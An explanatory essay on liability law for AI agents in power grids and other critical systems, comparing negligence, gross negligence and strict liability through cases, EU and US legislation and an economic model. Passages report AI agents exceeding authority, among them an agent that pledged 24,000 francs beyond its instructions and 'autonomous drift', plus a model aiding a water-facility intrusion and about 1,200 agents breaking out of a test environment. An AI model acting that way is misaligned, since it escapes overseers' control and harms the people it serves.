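Under a negligence rule, a court has to decide what the defendant should have done differently, and its answer can guide everyone else in the industry. The classic example concerns two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. A gale blew up off New Jersey, and a barge from each tow sank.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held two tugs liable for not carrying working radios. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before a gale, but neither tug received it because the only radios on board were the masters' own sets, which were not working. The tugs' owner could point out that only one company on the coast supplied radios to its tugs. Hand, who later wrote the formula for reasonable care, reasoned that a trade's usual practice is good evidence of what is careful, but that courts must decide in the end what care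 requires, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged". An adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it warned of dangers that a crew could learn about in no other way. Hand also held the barges liable because they were unfit for the voyage.

The decision addresses the worry that operators of AI in critical systems will all adopt the same low standard and then use it as a defence. A utility sued over a blackout could not excuse its missing AI records by showing that neighbouring utilities kept none either. The claimant's case would be stronger still if another utility did keep them, because Hand reasoned that when some companies have thought a device necessary, a court may conclude that the others were too slack.

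Defenders of the common law (law that judges develop through cases) see this flexibility as its main advantage over special legislation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, tells the history of the elevator. By 1905 a treatise on elevator law was in its second edition. It set out ordinary principles: build with sound materials, take due care, and do not assume that following custom is enough. Legislatures then added detailed rules. Many states, for example, barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute. Unlike the duty to take reasonable care, these rules became dated as elevators got faster. Dickinson expects AI statutes to age in the same way, and warns that the largest technology companies will help to write them.

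The history supports general rules over detailed ones, but it doesn't show that the general rule has to be negligence. "Pay for the harm your activity causes" is at least as general as "take reasonable care", and it would last just as long. Dickinson accepts this, calling strict liability "a viable path" for AI systems that physically injure users or bystanders. The article is mainly an argument against writing new law for each technology, so citing it against strict liability as such overstates what it shows.

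The most serious objection to the whole argument is that no settled standard of care for AI exists yet. Hand had unusually good evidence of what a careful master would have done. Four other tows had heard a milder forecast that day and taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and one of the defendants' own masters testified that he would have done the same if he had received the later report. Nobody can yet give a judge comparable evidence about supervising an AI agent. Competent engineers would disagree about how many simulated storms the agent should have handled before it went live, which switching decisions need a human's approval, and how long that human must have to think.

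The slowness of courts makes the problem worse. Hand ruled more than four years after the barges sank, but the delay did no harm because a radio did the same job in 1932 as in 1928. An AI agent may be obsolete in one year. A court that decided in 2030 what a careful operator should have done with a 2026 system might resolve the dispute fairly but give operators little guidance about the systems they were then using. Many claims also settle before a judge rules, and those add nothing to the standard. Operators therefore have to guess what it requires. Sykes notes that companies may take too much or too little care when they expect courts to misjudge what was reasonable, and that strict liability does not distort the injurer's care in this way.

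Defenders of the fault rule reply that judges have dealt with difficult technical evidence before, for instance on the design of chainsaws, with the help of experts. Courts also need not settle the whole standard at once. Many failures are likely to involve lapses that any engineer would recognise, such as giving a software tool far wider permissions than its task requires, which is close to Amazon's own explanation of its 2025 interruption. A court can call that careless without a theory of how to supervise AI. Regulators can supply other parts of the standard, for instance through the EU's safety duties. This reply seems right for crude mistakes. It does not show how to judge an operator that did roughly what everyone else did and whose agent failed anyway, and the missing standard is a real weakness of the fault rule in such cases.

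The other argument for not making such an operator pay is fairness. A hospital that tested its software, trained its nurses and kept its records has done all that anyone could reasonably ask, and it seems unfair to make it pay as though it had done none of this. Dickinson adds that people who cannot show that anyone wronged them have no claim on others, and that private insurance is a more efficient way to cover bad luck. But the patient was not careless either, and if one of them must bear the loss, the hospital at least chose to use the software. Private insurance also works better for a warehouse than for a patient who has none. Dickinson admits that the rule can be harsh when the defendant probably made a mistake that the AI's complexity hides.

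### Adapting negligence to AI agents

Several proposals would keep negligence but change how courts apply it. The old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a court presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only if someone in the defendant's position was careless. Dickinson's modern example is the litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning. A federal court in California let the claims go ahead in 2013 even though the claimants' expert could not identify the exact software bug. The doctrine is limited for AI agents because it relies on common experience of why such accidents happen. If even well-supervised agents sometimes make bad switching decisions, a bad decision is not much evidence of poor supervision.

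A second proposal, by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, would judge the AI by its results. As Dickinson reports it, an AI system performs a task reasonably if it causes less harm than the weighted average of everyone who performs that task, human or machine. Suppose that human dispatchers make 80 percent of the switching decisions on a country's grids and cause 10 blackouts per million decisions, while AI agents make the other 20 percent and cause 5. If the weights are these shares of the work, the average is

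0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9

An agent that causes 7 blackouts per million decisions would pass. Once AI agents make 80 percent of the decisions, at the same rates, the average falls to 6 and the same agent fails. The standard therefore tightens automatically as safer systems spread, and courts don't have to examine how the model works. But it needs good statistics, and large blackouts are too rare to provide them. A utility might run its agent for ten years without one and still not know whether the agent was better than average.

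Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts examine how the human and the agent were working together when things went wrong. In one case, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. His instructions covered seeking access but not pledging that much money. Yao would use the log of instructions and actions to find where the agent went beyond the task the human had authorised.

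Liability would then follow from the type of interaction at that point:

| How the human and the AI were working | Rule that Yao would apply |
|---|---|
| The human controls each step and uses the AI as a tool | Ordinary product liability for defects and missing warnings |
| The human sets a goal and the agent plans the steps, or the human carries out the AI's advice | Rules borrowed from the law on contractors, professional malpractice and careless misstatement |
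| The agent changes its own goals or acts without checking back ("autonomous drift") | Strict product liability, and the rules on employees who leave their assigned task |

A power-grid dispatcher might tell an agent to relieve an overloaded line. If the agent did this in a way the dispatcher had seen and approved, a court could ask whether approving it was careless. If the agent also switched off a neighbouring substation without the dispatcher's approval, that would look like drift. Yao proposes that developers build agents to a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent checks its constraints, discloses its uncertainty, confirms its plans as it goes and keeps a log that investigators can use. Negligence law currently lacks concrete duties like these.

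The framework gives only limited support to a pure fault rule. Where an agent departs from everything its operator approved, Yao turns to strict liability for the product, not for the operator. Supporters of strict liability worry most about these accidents. The method also depends on a complete log, which the operator or its supplier will usually hold.

California's AB 316, which Yao describes, helps claimants under any of these approaches. It stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. A utility sued there can still argue that it took reasonable care.

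### Blackouts and gross negligence

American law already holds many power companies to a lower standard than reasonable care. They owe their customers nothing for a blackout unless they were grossly negligent, meaning that they failed to take even slight care. This limit usually appears in the company's tariff, the terms of service that a state regulator approves together with its prices. Regulators accept it because a company that had to pay for every interruption would raise everyone's bills to recover the money.

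New York City's blackout of July 1977 shows how the limit works. Lightning struck transmission lines north of the city, and over the next hour Consolidated Edison's grid collapsed. A grocery company sued for spoiled food and lost business. The tariff protected Con Edison from claims for ordinary negligence, but the jury found gross negligence, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict in *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981). Part of the evidence was that the employee controlling the system had failed to shed load (cut off some customers to save the rest), although the statewide power pool's operators had urged him to.

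Replacing that employee with an AI agent might have changed the result. The jury would have had no employee's conduct to judge, so the claimant would have to show that the company failed to use even slight care in choosing or supervising the agent. A company that had tested the agent at all could probably defeat that claim. The grid company's customers would probably recover nothing under a tariff like Con Edison's, even if the company left out its independent check and so failed Hand's test.

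Even gross negligence doesn't make an operator liable to everyone who is hurt. On the second day of the same blackout, Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant in Queens, fell on the dark stairs to his building's basement. He was going there for water because the electric pump that supplied his flat had stopped. Strauss had a contract with Con Edison for his own flat, but the landlord had the contract for the common areas, including the stairs. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the same court decided that Con Edison owed him no duty there, however careless it had been. The majority feared that liability to everyone hurt in a citywide blackout would be crushing. Judge Meyer, dissenting, would have required the company to prove that the burden would be that great before denying Strauss's claim.

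For blackouts, the practical alternative to strict liability is often a rule much weaker than negligence. A law making operators liable for negligence would strengthen many customers' claims if it overrode the tariffs. A legislature that chose strict liability would still have to decide whether someone like Strauss could claim. California's treatment of wildfires shows that a state can hold its power companies to a far stricter standard when their equipment burns property than courts usually apply to blackouts.

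### The CrowdStrike outage and Delta's claim

Contracts can weaken fault-based liability just as tariffs do. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines grounded flights. The cause was an ordinary programming and testing failure that did not involve AI, but a single AI supplier's mistake could also reach many critical systems within minutes, as CrowdStrike's did.

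Delta Air Lines recovered more slowly than its competitors and cancelled about 7,000 flights. It put its losses at roughly $500 million and sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. CrowdStrike blamed the slow recovery on Delta's own systems and decisions, and said their contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions. If the cap held, Delta would collect perhaps one or two percent of its claimed losses even if it proved ordinary carelessness.

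Delta alleged gross negligence because Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse it. Delta said CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on even one computer before sending it to everyone. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of the lawsuit to proceed, including the gross negligence claim. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent or whether the cap applied.

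A group of passengers who sued CrowdStrike directly did worse. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case without deciding whether the company had been careless. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state-law claims related to airlines' prices, routes or services, and the judge applied it even though CrowdStrike is not an airline.

The CrowdStrike outage offers some support for the view that fault rules develop standards. Testing an update before release and sending it to a few machines first are precautions as cheap and obvious as the tugs' radios, and within weeks of the outage CrowdStrike promised to stage its releases. But publicity and angry customers brought about that promise long before any court judgment could have. The outage is less encouraging about compensation. If the law made operators strictly liable to the public and left supply contracts alone, a company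 in Delta's position could owe its customers hundreds of millions and recover only a few million from the supplier that made the mistake.

### Bills that would require more than carelessness

Some legislators would require more than carelessness before AI companies are liable. In Illinois, a 2026 bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers of the most expensive AI models from liability for "critical harms", a category that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on safety and transparency. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that had merely failed to notice an obvious one would have owed nothing.

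OpenAI supported the bill and then backed away, while Anthropic opposed it. Oddly, a developer whose careless testing led to 500 serious injuries might have been immune under its terms, although one whose careless testing led to 50 would have faced an ordinary negligence claim. The court decided *Strauss* out of fear of crushing liability, and that fear could justify some limit on claims as large as the first. A cap on damages would address it and still give the developer a reason to be careful.

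At the federal level, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield developers from civil claims over errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers must publish a model card and the model's design specifications, which describe what the system can do and where it fails. The shield does not cover recklessness, deliberate misconduct or fraud. Doctors remain liable for ordinary carelessness, so in a hospital the bill would leave most of the legal risk with the people who use the system. That is defensible if the published documents let a doctor judge when to distrust the software. Otherwise, a patient harmed by a mistake that only the developer could have caught may have no one to sue.

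Both bills concern developers, and neither would relieve a utility of its own duty of care. In July 2026 Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The audits could help with the main weakness in the case for negligence, the lack of evidence about what counts as reasonable care, because auditors must decide what adequate testing and supervision look like and courts could later use those judgements as evidence. But the audits will cover the companies that build the models, so a judge deciding how a water company should have supervised its agent will still need other evidence.

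## The case for making developers pay instead

A utility can test an AI agent and limit what it may do, but usually cannot retrain the underlying model. Supporters of developer liability conclude that the developer should pay when the system fails, as a carmaker does when a defective car injures someone. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks want developers to bear financial responsibility for the safety of their products, and prefer existing liability law to new rules. But few precedents address who pays when an AI agent causes damage, and Eastland notes that the developer and the user both shape what a model does.

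### From careless makers to defective products

In the nineteenth century, people hurt by a product could usually sue only the business that sold it to them. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the carmaker after a wooden wheel collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and had not inspected it properly. The driver still had to prove that Buick was careless.

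Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a restaurant's refrigerator when one broke in her hand and cut it badly. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the state's Supreme Court upheld her award because the jury could infer carelessness from the accident itself. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but would have held the bottler liable without a finding of fault. He wanted the law to place responsibility "wherever it will most effectively reduce the hazards to life and health". A manufacturer can foresee some dangers and stop others from recurring. It can also insure against injuries and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product. An injured customer who doesn't know how the factory works can hardly challenge the manufacturer's evidence of care.

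Traynor's reasoning applies to AI developers too, perhaps with more force, since a training run is harder to understand than a bottling plant. But he had in mind products that people use without inspecting them, whereas a utility tests its agent, configures it and connects it to the grid. His reasoning therefore supports developer liability most strongly for weaknesses that a competent operator's tests would not reveal.

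Traynor's view became law in California nineteen years later. William Greenman was shaping a piece of wood on a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him, when the wood flew out and struck his forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had missed the deadline for giving notice under warranty law. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), Traynor wrote for a unanimous court that the claim did not depend on a warranty. The court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone, if it sold the product knowing that buyers would not inspect it for defects.

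The American Law Institute adopted a similar rule in 1965, in section 402A of its Restatement (Second), and most states followed. Commercial sellers became liable for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to users, even if the sellers had taken all possible care. The institute left open whether bystanders could also sue, but courts soon allowed them to. Someone hurt in a blackout would need that extension, because the utility, rather than the injured person, bought the AI agent.

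Strict liability is easy to apply to a cracked bottle, because a court can compare it with the sound ones. It is harder to apply when the complaint is about the design and every item is as the manufacturer intended. In 1998 the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability adopted a test for design defects that comes close to negligence. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it, so courts end up applying something like the Hand test. Some states have rules that favor claimants more. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

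### Finding a defect in a trained model

Copies of a model are normally identical, so most disputes will be about design. An expert witness in a chainsaw case can point to a missing guard and show the court a saw that has one, but a large model has no comparable part. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusted automatically, and no engineer chose the ones that led to a bad switching decision.

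The obvious alternative design is the same model with better training. If the grid company's agent misjudged the effect of ice on a line, an expert could say that the developer should have trained it on more winter storms. Proving this might require training such a model and testing it in the same situation, which would take the developer's data and, for the largest models, tens of millions of dollars of computing. Even if the new model handled ice better, it might handle heatwaves worse. Under the Restatement (Third), an alternative that creates equally serious dangers elsewhere is not reasonable.

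A single bad decision does not prove much either, since an agent that goes wrong once in 100,000 decisions may be better than anything else on the market. Claimants would probably do better to compare failure rates. If they can obtain a record of the agent's inputs, they can replay the situation a thousand times with that agent and a thousand times with a competing product that was on sale at the time. If the agent cuts off the district in 80 runs and the competitor does so in 2, they can point to an existing alternative design, though they would still have to show that it was no worse in other conditions.

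Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars claimants from proving a defect by comparing the system with the developer's improved next version. But if the developer disputes that a safer design was feasible, claimants may use the next version to show that it was.

The software around the model is easier to challenge. A claimant could argue that the developer should have supplied the agent with a limit on how many customers it may cut off without approval. Such a limit is cheap to add, and an expert can demonstrate it in court. Similarly, the family in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* based their claims on the design of the chatbot app, not on the ideas it expressed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. On a power grid, though, the operator often chooses these settings, so the argument may support holding the operator liable.

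The developer of a general-purpose model has another defence. American courts generally do not hold the maker of a sound component liable when another firm builds it into a dangerous product, unless the maker played a substantial part in integrating it. If a model works well for most customers and fails only after a software company has adapted it for the power grid, the software company is the more likely defendant.

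### The new European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, removes several of these obstacles. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) explains that lawyers took that directive to cover only tangible goods. The new directive lists software as a product, and its preamble names AI systems, including those customers use through the cloud. Free and open-source software is outside the directive unless someone supplies it commercially. An agent that a utility bought in 2025 could still come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, because the preamble treats such a product as new, even if the change comes from an update or the system's own learning.

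Claimants do not have to propose another design. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product keeps learning and how it interacts with other products. The EU's Court of Justice read the similar test in the old directive generously in *Boston Scientific* (2015), holding that if a series of pacemakers has an abnormally high risk of failure, a court may treat every pacemaker in the series as defective without examining the individual device. A comparable approach to AI would let claimants rely on a model's failure rate instead of having to explain a particular decision. The new directive also makes defect and causation easier to prove in difficult cases. It is uncertain how much safety the public may expect of an AI agent on a grid. Courts might compare the agent with the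 dispatchers it replaced or with the best competing product, and those standards could differ widely.

The manufacturer pays under the directive, and the maker of a defective component, such as the model inside an agent, may also have to pay. An operator that only uses the system does not pay, but it counts as a manufacturer if it develops AI for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's system outside the original manufacturer's control.

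In most countries, developers can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But proof that the software was safe when first sold does not excuse a developer for issuing a dangerous update or failing to supply an update needed for safety.

Only individuals can claim, although insurers may take over their claims. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but excludes property used only for work and data used professionally. It also excludes pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury or damage to property.

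Business losses from a blackout therefore fall outside the directive. A restaurant company cannot claim for spoiled food or a lost evening's sales, because it is not an individual. A self-employed baker cannot claim for ruined dough, because it was for work, or for missed sales, because they are pure economic loss. If the blackout injured the baker, the claim could include income lost through the injury. Businesses may still sue the developer under a contract or national rules on fault. Most losses from a payment failure would also fall outside the directive.

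Electricity is a product under both directives, so a grid company may be a manufacturer as well as an operator. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network company liable for a surge that damaged a customer's household appliances. The court decided that the company had produced the electricity it supplied because it changed the voltage. The same reasoning could apply if an AI agent caused the surge. It would not cover an ordinary power cut, because the customer receives no product that could be defective.

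### Proposals in the United States

American reformers disagree about whether operators should share the cost. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published two model bills for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) and the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. In the U.S. Senate, Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in 2025. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the *AI Agent Accountability Act* on 1 October 2026.

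| Bill | Who pays | For what | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm | The model caused the harm |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and operators | Harm from a defective frontier model | A defect, and that the defendant's conduct helped to cause the harm |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and operators in some cases | Injury, property damage, financial loss and other harm | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect, and that it caused the harm |
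| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of AI agents | Damage from hacking | What the operator knew, or that the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known the danger |

Under the ARCH Act, the legislature would declare that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to debate the question. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose one that could cause a catastrophe and whose developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run. Harm is catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or "significant disruption of critical infrastructure". Illinois's SB 3444 used similar figures to protect developers instead.

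The bill does not define "significant", the word that largely determines how it applies to critical systems. The grid company's 200-million-dollar blackout would fall below the property threshold but might well count as a significant disruption. The bill also does not specify which losses victims can recover, so it's unclear whether a restaurant could claim its lost revenue.

The ARCH Act exempts operators, firms that adapt a frontier model, and suppliers of the cloud computing it runs on. The exemption covers only claims under the Act, so victims could still sue a utility for negligence. The bill therefore adds strict liability for the developer to the operator's existing liability. But it exempts single-task models, so victims' rights could depend on whether their utility had bought a specialist grid model or an agent that uses a general one. The general model's developer might also have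 to pay in full for a mistake by the firm that adapted it. The bill lets the developer claim a contribution only from other frontier developers, though a state's general law might allow a claim against anyone else who was careless.

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill divides the burden more evenly. It treats the developer as the manufacturer, but distributors and operators share liability for a defective model if their own conduct helped to cause the harm. In judging whether the model was defective, a court must consider whether people could have stopped it in time under realistic conditions. This test is sensible for a control room, where an override button is of little use if the dispatcher has two seconds to press it. Claimants could also rely on inadequate testing or poor documentation, which is easier than explaining how a trained model works internally. But the more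 a court relies on such evidence, the closer it comes to judging whether the developer was careful, as it would under fault-based liability.

The AI LEAD Act covers much more of the market, including ordinary predictive software as well as frontier models. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so a restaurant company could sue a developer for the evening's lost income, which the European directive leaves out. Bexis (2025), writing on the Drug and Device Law blog, points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which matters little when every copy is the same. The bill's definition of design is more important. It includes the choice of training data, the testing, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a developer could hardly argue that it never designed the behaviour that caused the blackout.

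Claimants would usually have to show a reasonable alternative design, except when the design is "manifestly unreasonable". The draft is unclear about when this requirement applies, because it uses the wording of the strict liability claim but refers to the provision on careless design. If a court applied the requirement to both claims, the strict claim would lose much of its advantage.

An operator is liable under the AI LEAD Act if it substantially modifies the system or deliberately misuses it. It is also liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A utility that used a foreign model might therefore have to pay for harm caused by the model's defects, which gives it a reason to choose a solvent supplier that American courts can reach. But the bill creates no claim against an operator that uses an agent as intended and supervises it badly. Victims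 would have to sue for negligence under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict.

The rule on misuse may let developers avoid liability. A developer could forbid customers in its terms from using its model to control a power grid, and a utility that did so anyway could take on the developer's liability. That is fair if the developer really turns such customers away, but not if it knowingly sells to utilities despite the ban.

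The AI Agent Accountability Act is much narrower. It would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). An operator would be liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage, and a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, in Chinese). The bill therefore demands more care from developers than from operators.

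At a Senate hearing before the announcement, a cybersecurity executive described how a model had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 credential attacks. In that case, the attacker was operating the AI and the water company was the victim. The bill might help such a company sue the model's developer, but it would not help customers who lost their water because the company's own agent closed the wrong valve. It is also uncertain whether the bill will pass, because Hawley's support for new AI regulation conflicts with the position of much of the Republican Party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

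Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm. Most victims of a blackout are third parties, because they never dealt with the developer. Making it easier to sue will help them most if they no longer have to prove carelessness or a defect.

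### Who can prevent the harm

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz argue that autonomy shifts control from owners and users towards producers, which may justify giving producers more responsibility. An AI developer chooses the training data, tests the model and corrects its faults. It may also learn of failures from all its customers, while each utility sees only its own. One correction by the developer can then protect everybody.

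But the operator still controls a lot. The grid company decides which lines the agent may switch, which decisions need approval and how dispatchers take over when something goes wrong. It knows which substation supplies the hospital. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know that someone is using it on a grid. Amazon blamed its 2025 interruption on an engineer's overly wide permissions, which are also the operator's responsibility to set.

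Control over updates depends on how the developer supplies the model. If the utility uses it through the cloud, the developer can repair a fault overnight, but it can also change a system the utility has already tested. If the utility has downloaded the model, it can keep a version it trusts, but the developer cannot repair that copy. The ARCH Act would hold a developer that releases a model for download strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release. Because the developer lacks control after release, the better argument for this liability is that it had full control over the decision to release the model.

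The incidents that prompted the recent bills are little help in deciding how to divide responsibility between developers and operators, because in some of them the developer was also the operator. In one, which 葉 describes, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment. OpenAI had built the agents and was running the test, whereas a utility that rents a model from another company is only the operator.

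*Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) reports that the European Commission's 2019 expert group wanted to place losses on the "cheapest cost-avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, or on the party that can insure most cheaply. This works when one party is clearly better placed, but often both the developer and the operator can help prevent the harm.

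Suppose the grid company's developer could spend 0.6 million dollars a year on extra winter tests, and the company could spend 0.4 million to limit how much power the agent may reroute at once. Either precaution alone would halve the 2 percent yearly chance of a 200-million-dollar blackout, and both together would reduce it to 0.5 percent.

| Precautions | Yearly chance of a blackout | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total cost |
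|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Developer's tests only | 1% | $2 million | $0.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Operator's limit only | 1% | $2 million | $0.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Both | 0.5% | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |

Taking both precautions costs least overall. If only the developer has to pay for blackouts, it will run the tests, but the grid company can save 0.4 million by not setting the limit. If only the grid company has to pay, it will set the limit, but the developer can skip the tests. Reputation and regulation will reduce these effects, but releasing either party completely still gives up some cheap protection.

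A contract could solve the problem in principle. If the grid company had to pay for every blackout, it would gain by offering the developer up to 1 million dollars for tests that cost 0.6 million. Li and colleagues explain that such bargains may fail because negotiation can be expensive and the companies along the supply chain know different things about the system. For example, the grid company will not pay for winter tests if nobody has told it that the agent performs badly in icy conditions.

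### Joint liability, recourse and contracts

Legislators can also make developers and operators jointly and severally liable, so that the victim can collect the full amount from either one. Whichever pays can then recover the other's share through a recourse claim. The European Parliament's 2020 plan would have applied this rule to frontend and backend operators. Under the new European directive, an operator's carelessness does not reduce what a developer owes the victim for a defective product.

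Joint liability spares victims the dispute over each defendant's share of the blame, but a developer that was 10 percent responsible may have to pay all the damages if the small firm that adapted its model is bankrupt. That is unjust to the developer, although the alternative is to leave the loss with a victim who was not responsible at all.

Contracts can also limit recourse. Suppose a court holds the grid company and its developer jointly liable for the 200-million-dollar blackout and finds the developer 70 percent responsible. The victims collect the whole sum from the grid company, which should then recover 140 million from the developer. But if the supply contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, say 3 million, the grid company bears the remaining 197 million. An indemnity can go further and require the operator to reimburse the developer for claims that victims bring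 directly against the developer, in which case a law that makes developers pay would achieve little beyond adding legal costs.

The Future of Life Institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that frontier developers use contracts in this way against smaller firms that can barely test or fix the model. It cites no contracts, so it is hard to tell how common or severe such terms are. But a software supplier can try to limit its liability to a small fraction of a large customer's losses, as CrowdStrike did when it invoked a cap against Delta.

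Both of the Institute's bills would void any clause that makes another company indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bills. That would stop the developer from passing a victim's claim back to the utility. The ban might not help a utility that has paid for its own negligence and wants to recover part of the money, because that claim could arise under other law and the cap might still apply. The AI LEAD Act is broader, barring a developer from unreasonably limiting its liability to an operator, under the Act or state law, for harm the system causes. Courts would have to decide which limits are unreasonable.

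There is a case for allowing some of these clauses. A large utility has engineers who can test an agent and lawyers who can negotiate, and it may accept more of the risk in return for a lower price. If the law forbids this, the developer may charge more or refuse to supply power grids. The public has less reason to object if victims can still collect in full, although a cap also weakens the developer's reason to run its winter tests. A small rural hospital, by contrast, will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms or do without the software.

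## Whether strict liability makes operators more careful

Suppose the law makes the operator pay, whatever it may later recover from its supplier. In the standard economic model, an operator that pays for every accident takes the same precautions as one that pays only for careless accidents, but the two rules lead to different amounts of the dangerous activity. Studies of real accidents support parts of this model, but those studies cover chemical plants, factories and mines.

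### Care level and activity level

Economists distinguish a company's care level, meaning how carefully it does something, from its activity level, meaning how much of it the company does. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, built a model on this distinction. An injurer chooses a level of care x and a level of activity y. Each unit of activity causes expected harm l(x) to other people, which falls as care rises, and a(x, y) is the injurer's own benefit after the cost of its precautions. The net benefit to society is

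W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm, y × l(x). Its profit then equals W, so the choice that is best for the injurer is also best for society. Under negligence, an injurer that takes due care pays nothing for the harm. It considers only a(x, y) and expands the activity until doing more brings it no further benefit. Shavell gives the example of a careful driver who goes out on a whim. The trip slightly increases the risk to pedestrians, but the driver has no financial reason to consider that.

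The grid company would behave the same way. Assume for now that victims can prove what caused a blackout, that the company can pay them in full, and that its human dispatchers cause no blackouts. As before, the agent saves $2.5 million a year, and the check costs $1.5 million and cuts the expected harm from $4 million to $2 million. The table shows yearly gains and losses compared with not using the agent.

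| Choice | Company under negligence | Company under strict liability | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent without the check | −$1.5 million | −$1.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| Agent with the check | +$1 million | −$1 million | −$1 million |

If the company skips the check, it is careless and pays for blackouts under either rule, so both rules give it a reason to install the check. Once the check is installed, a company under negligence keeps $1 million of its savings and doesn't have to pay for the $2 million of harm that the agent still causes, so it uses the agent even though society loses $1 million a year. Under strict liability it would have to pay the $2 million, so it does not use the agent.

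Suppose the company could also let the agent act alone only in calm weather, which would keep $2 million of the savings and cut the remaining harm to $0.2 million. Under strict liability, it would gain $0.3 million from this limited use (2.0 − 1.5 − 0.2) and would choose it. Under negligence, it would gain $0.5 million from limited use but $1 million from full use, so it would choose full use unless it expected a court to find full use careless.

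A court might well require the company to switch the agent off in storms, since doing so costs $0.5 million and prevents $1.8 million of harm, which passes the Hand test. Shavell points out that the level of activity matters in the model only because courts leave it out of the standard of care. They leave it out because they would need a lot of information to decide, for example, how many miles a person ought to drive. But an AI agent's settings show which decisions it may take alone, and a court can examine them like any other precaution. Strict liability and negligence may therefore differ less for AI agents than for drivers. They still differ when a court would have to decide whether the company should have used the agent at all.

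Shavell also identifies two ways to reduce excessive activity without strict liability. Courts could demand more care than the Hand test requires, which would discourage the activity by making it more expensive. Or the legislature could keep negligence and tax the activity. A yearly tax of $2 million on the agent would stop the grid company from using it, and the frozen-food warehouse would still have a reason to buy a generator. No liability rule can achieve both results perfectly, because the injurer and the victim would each have to bear the whole loss. But the legislature would have to set the tax before the accidents happen, and nobody could yet estimate the risk of a new AI agent with much confidence.

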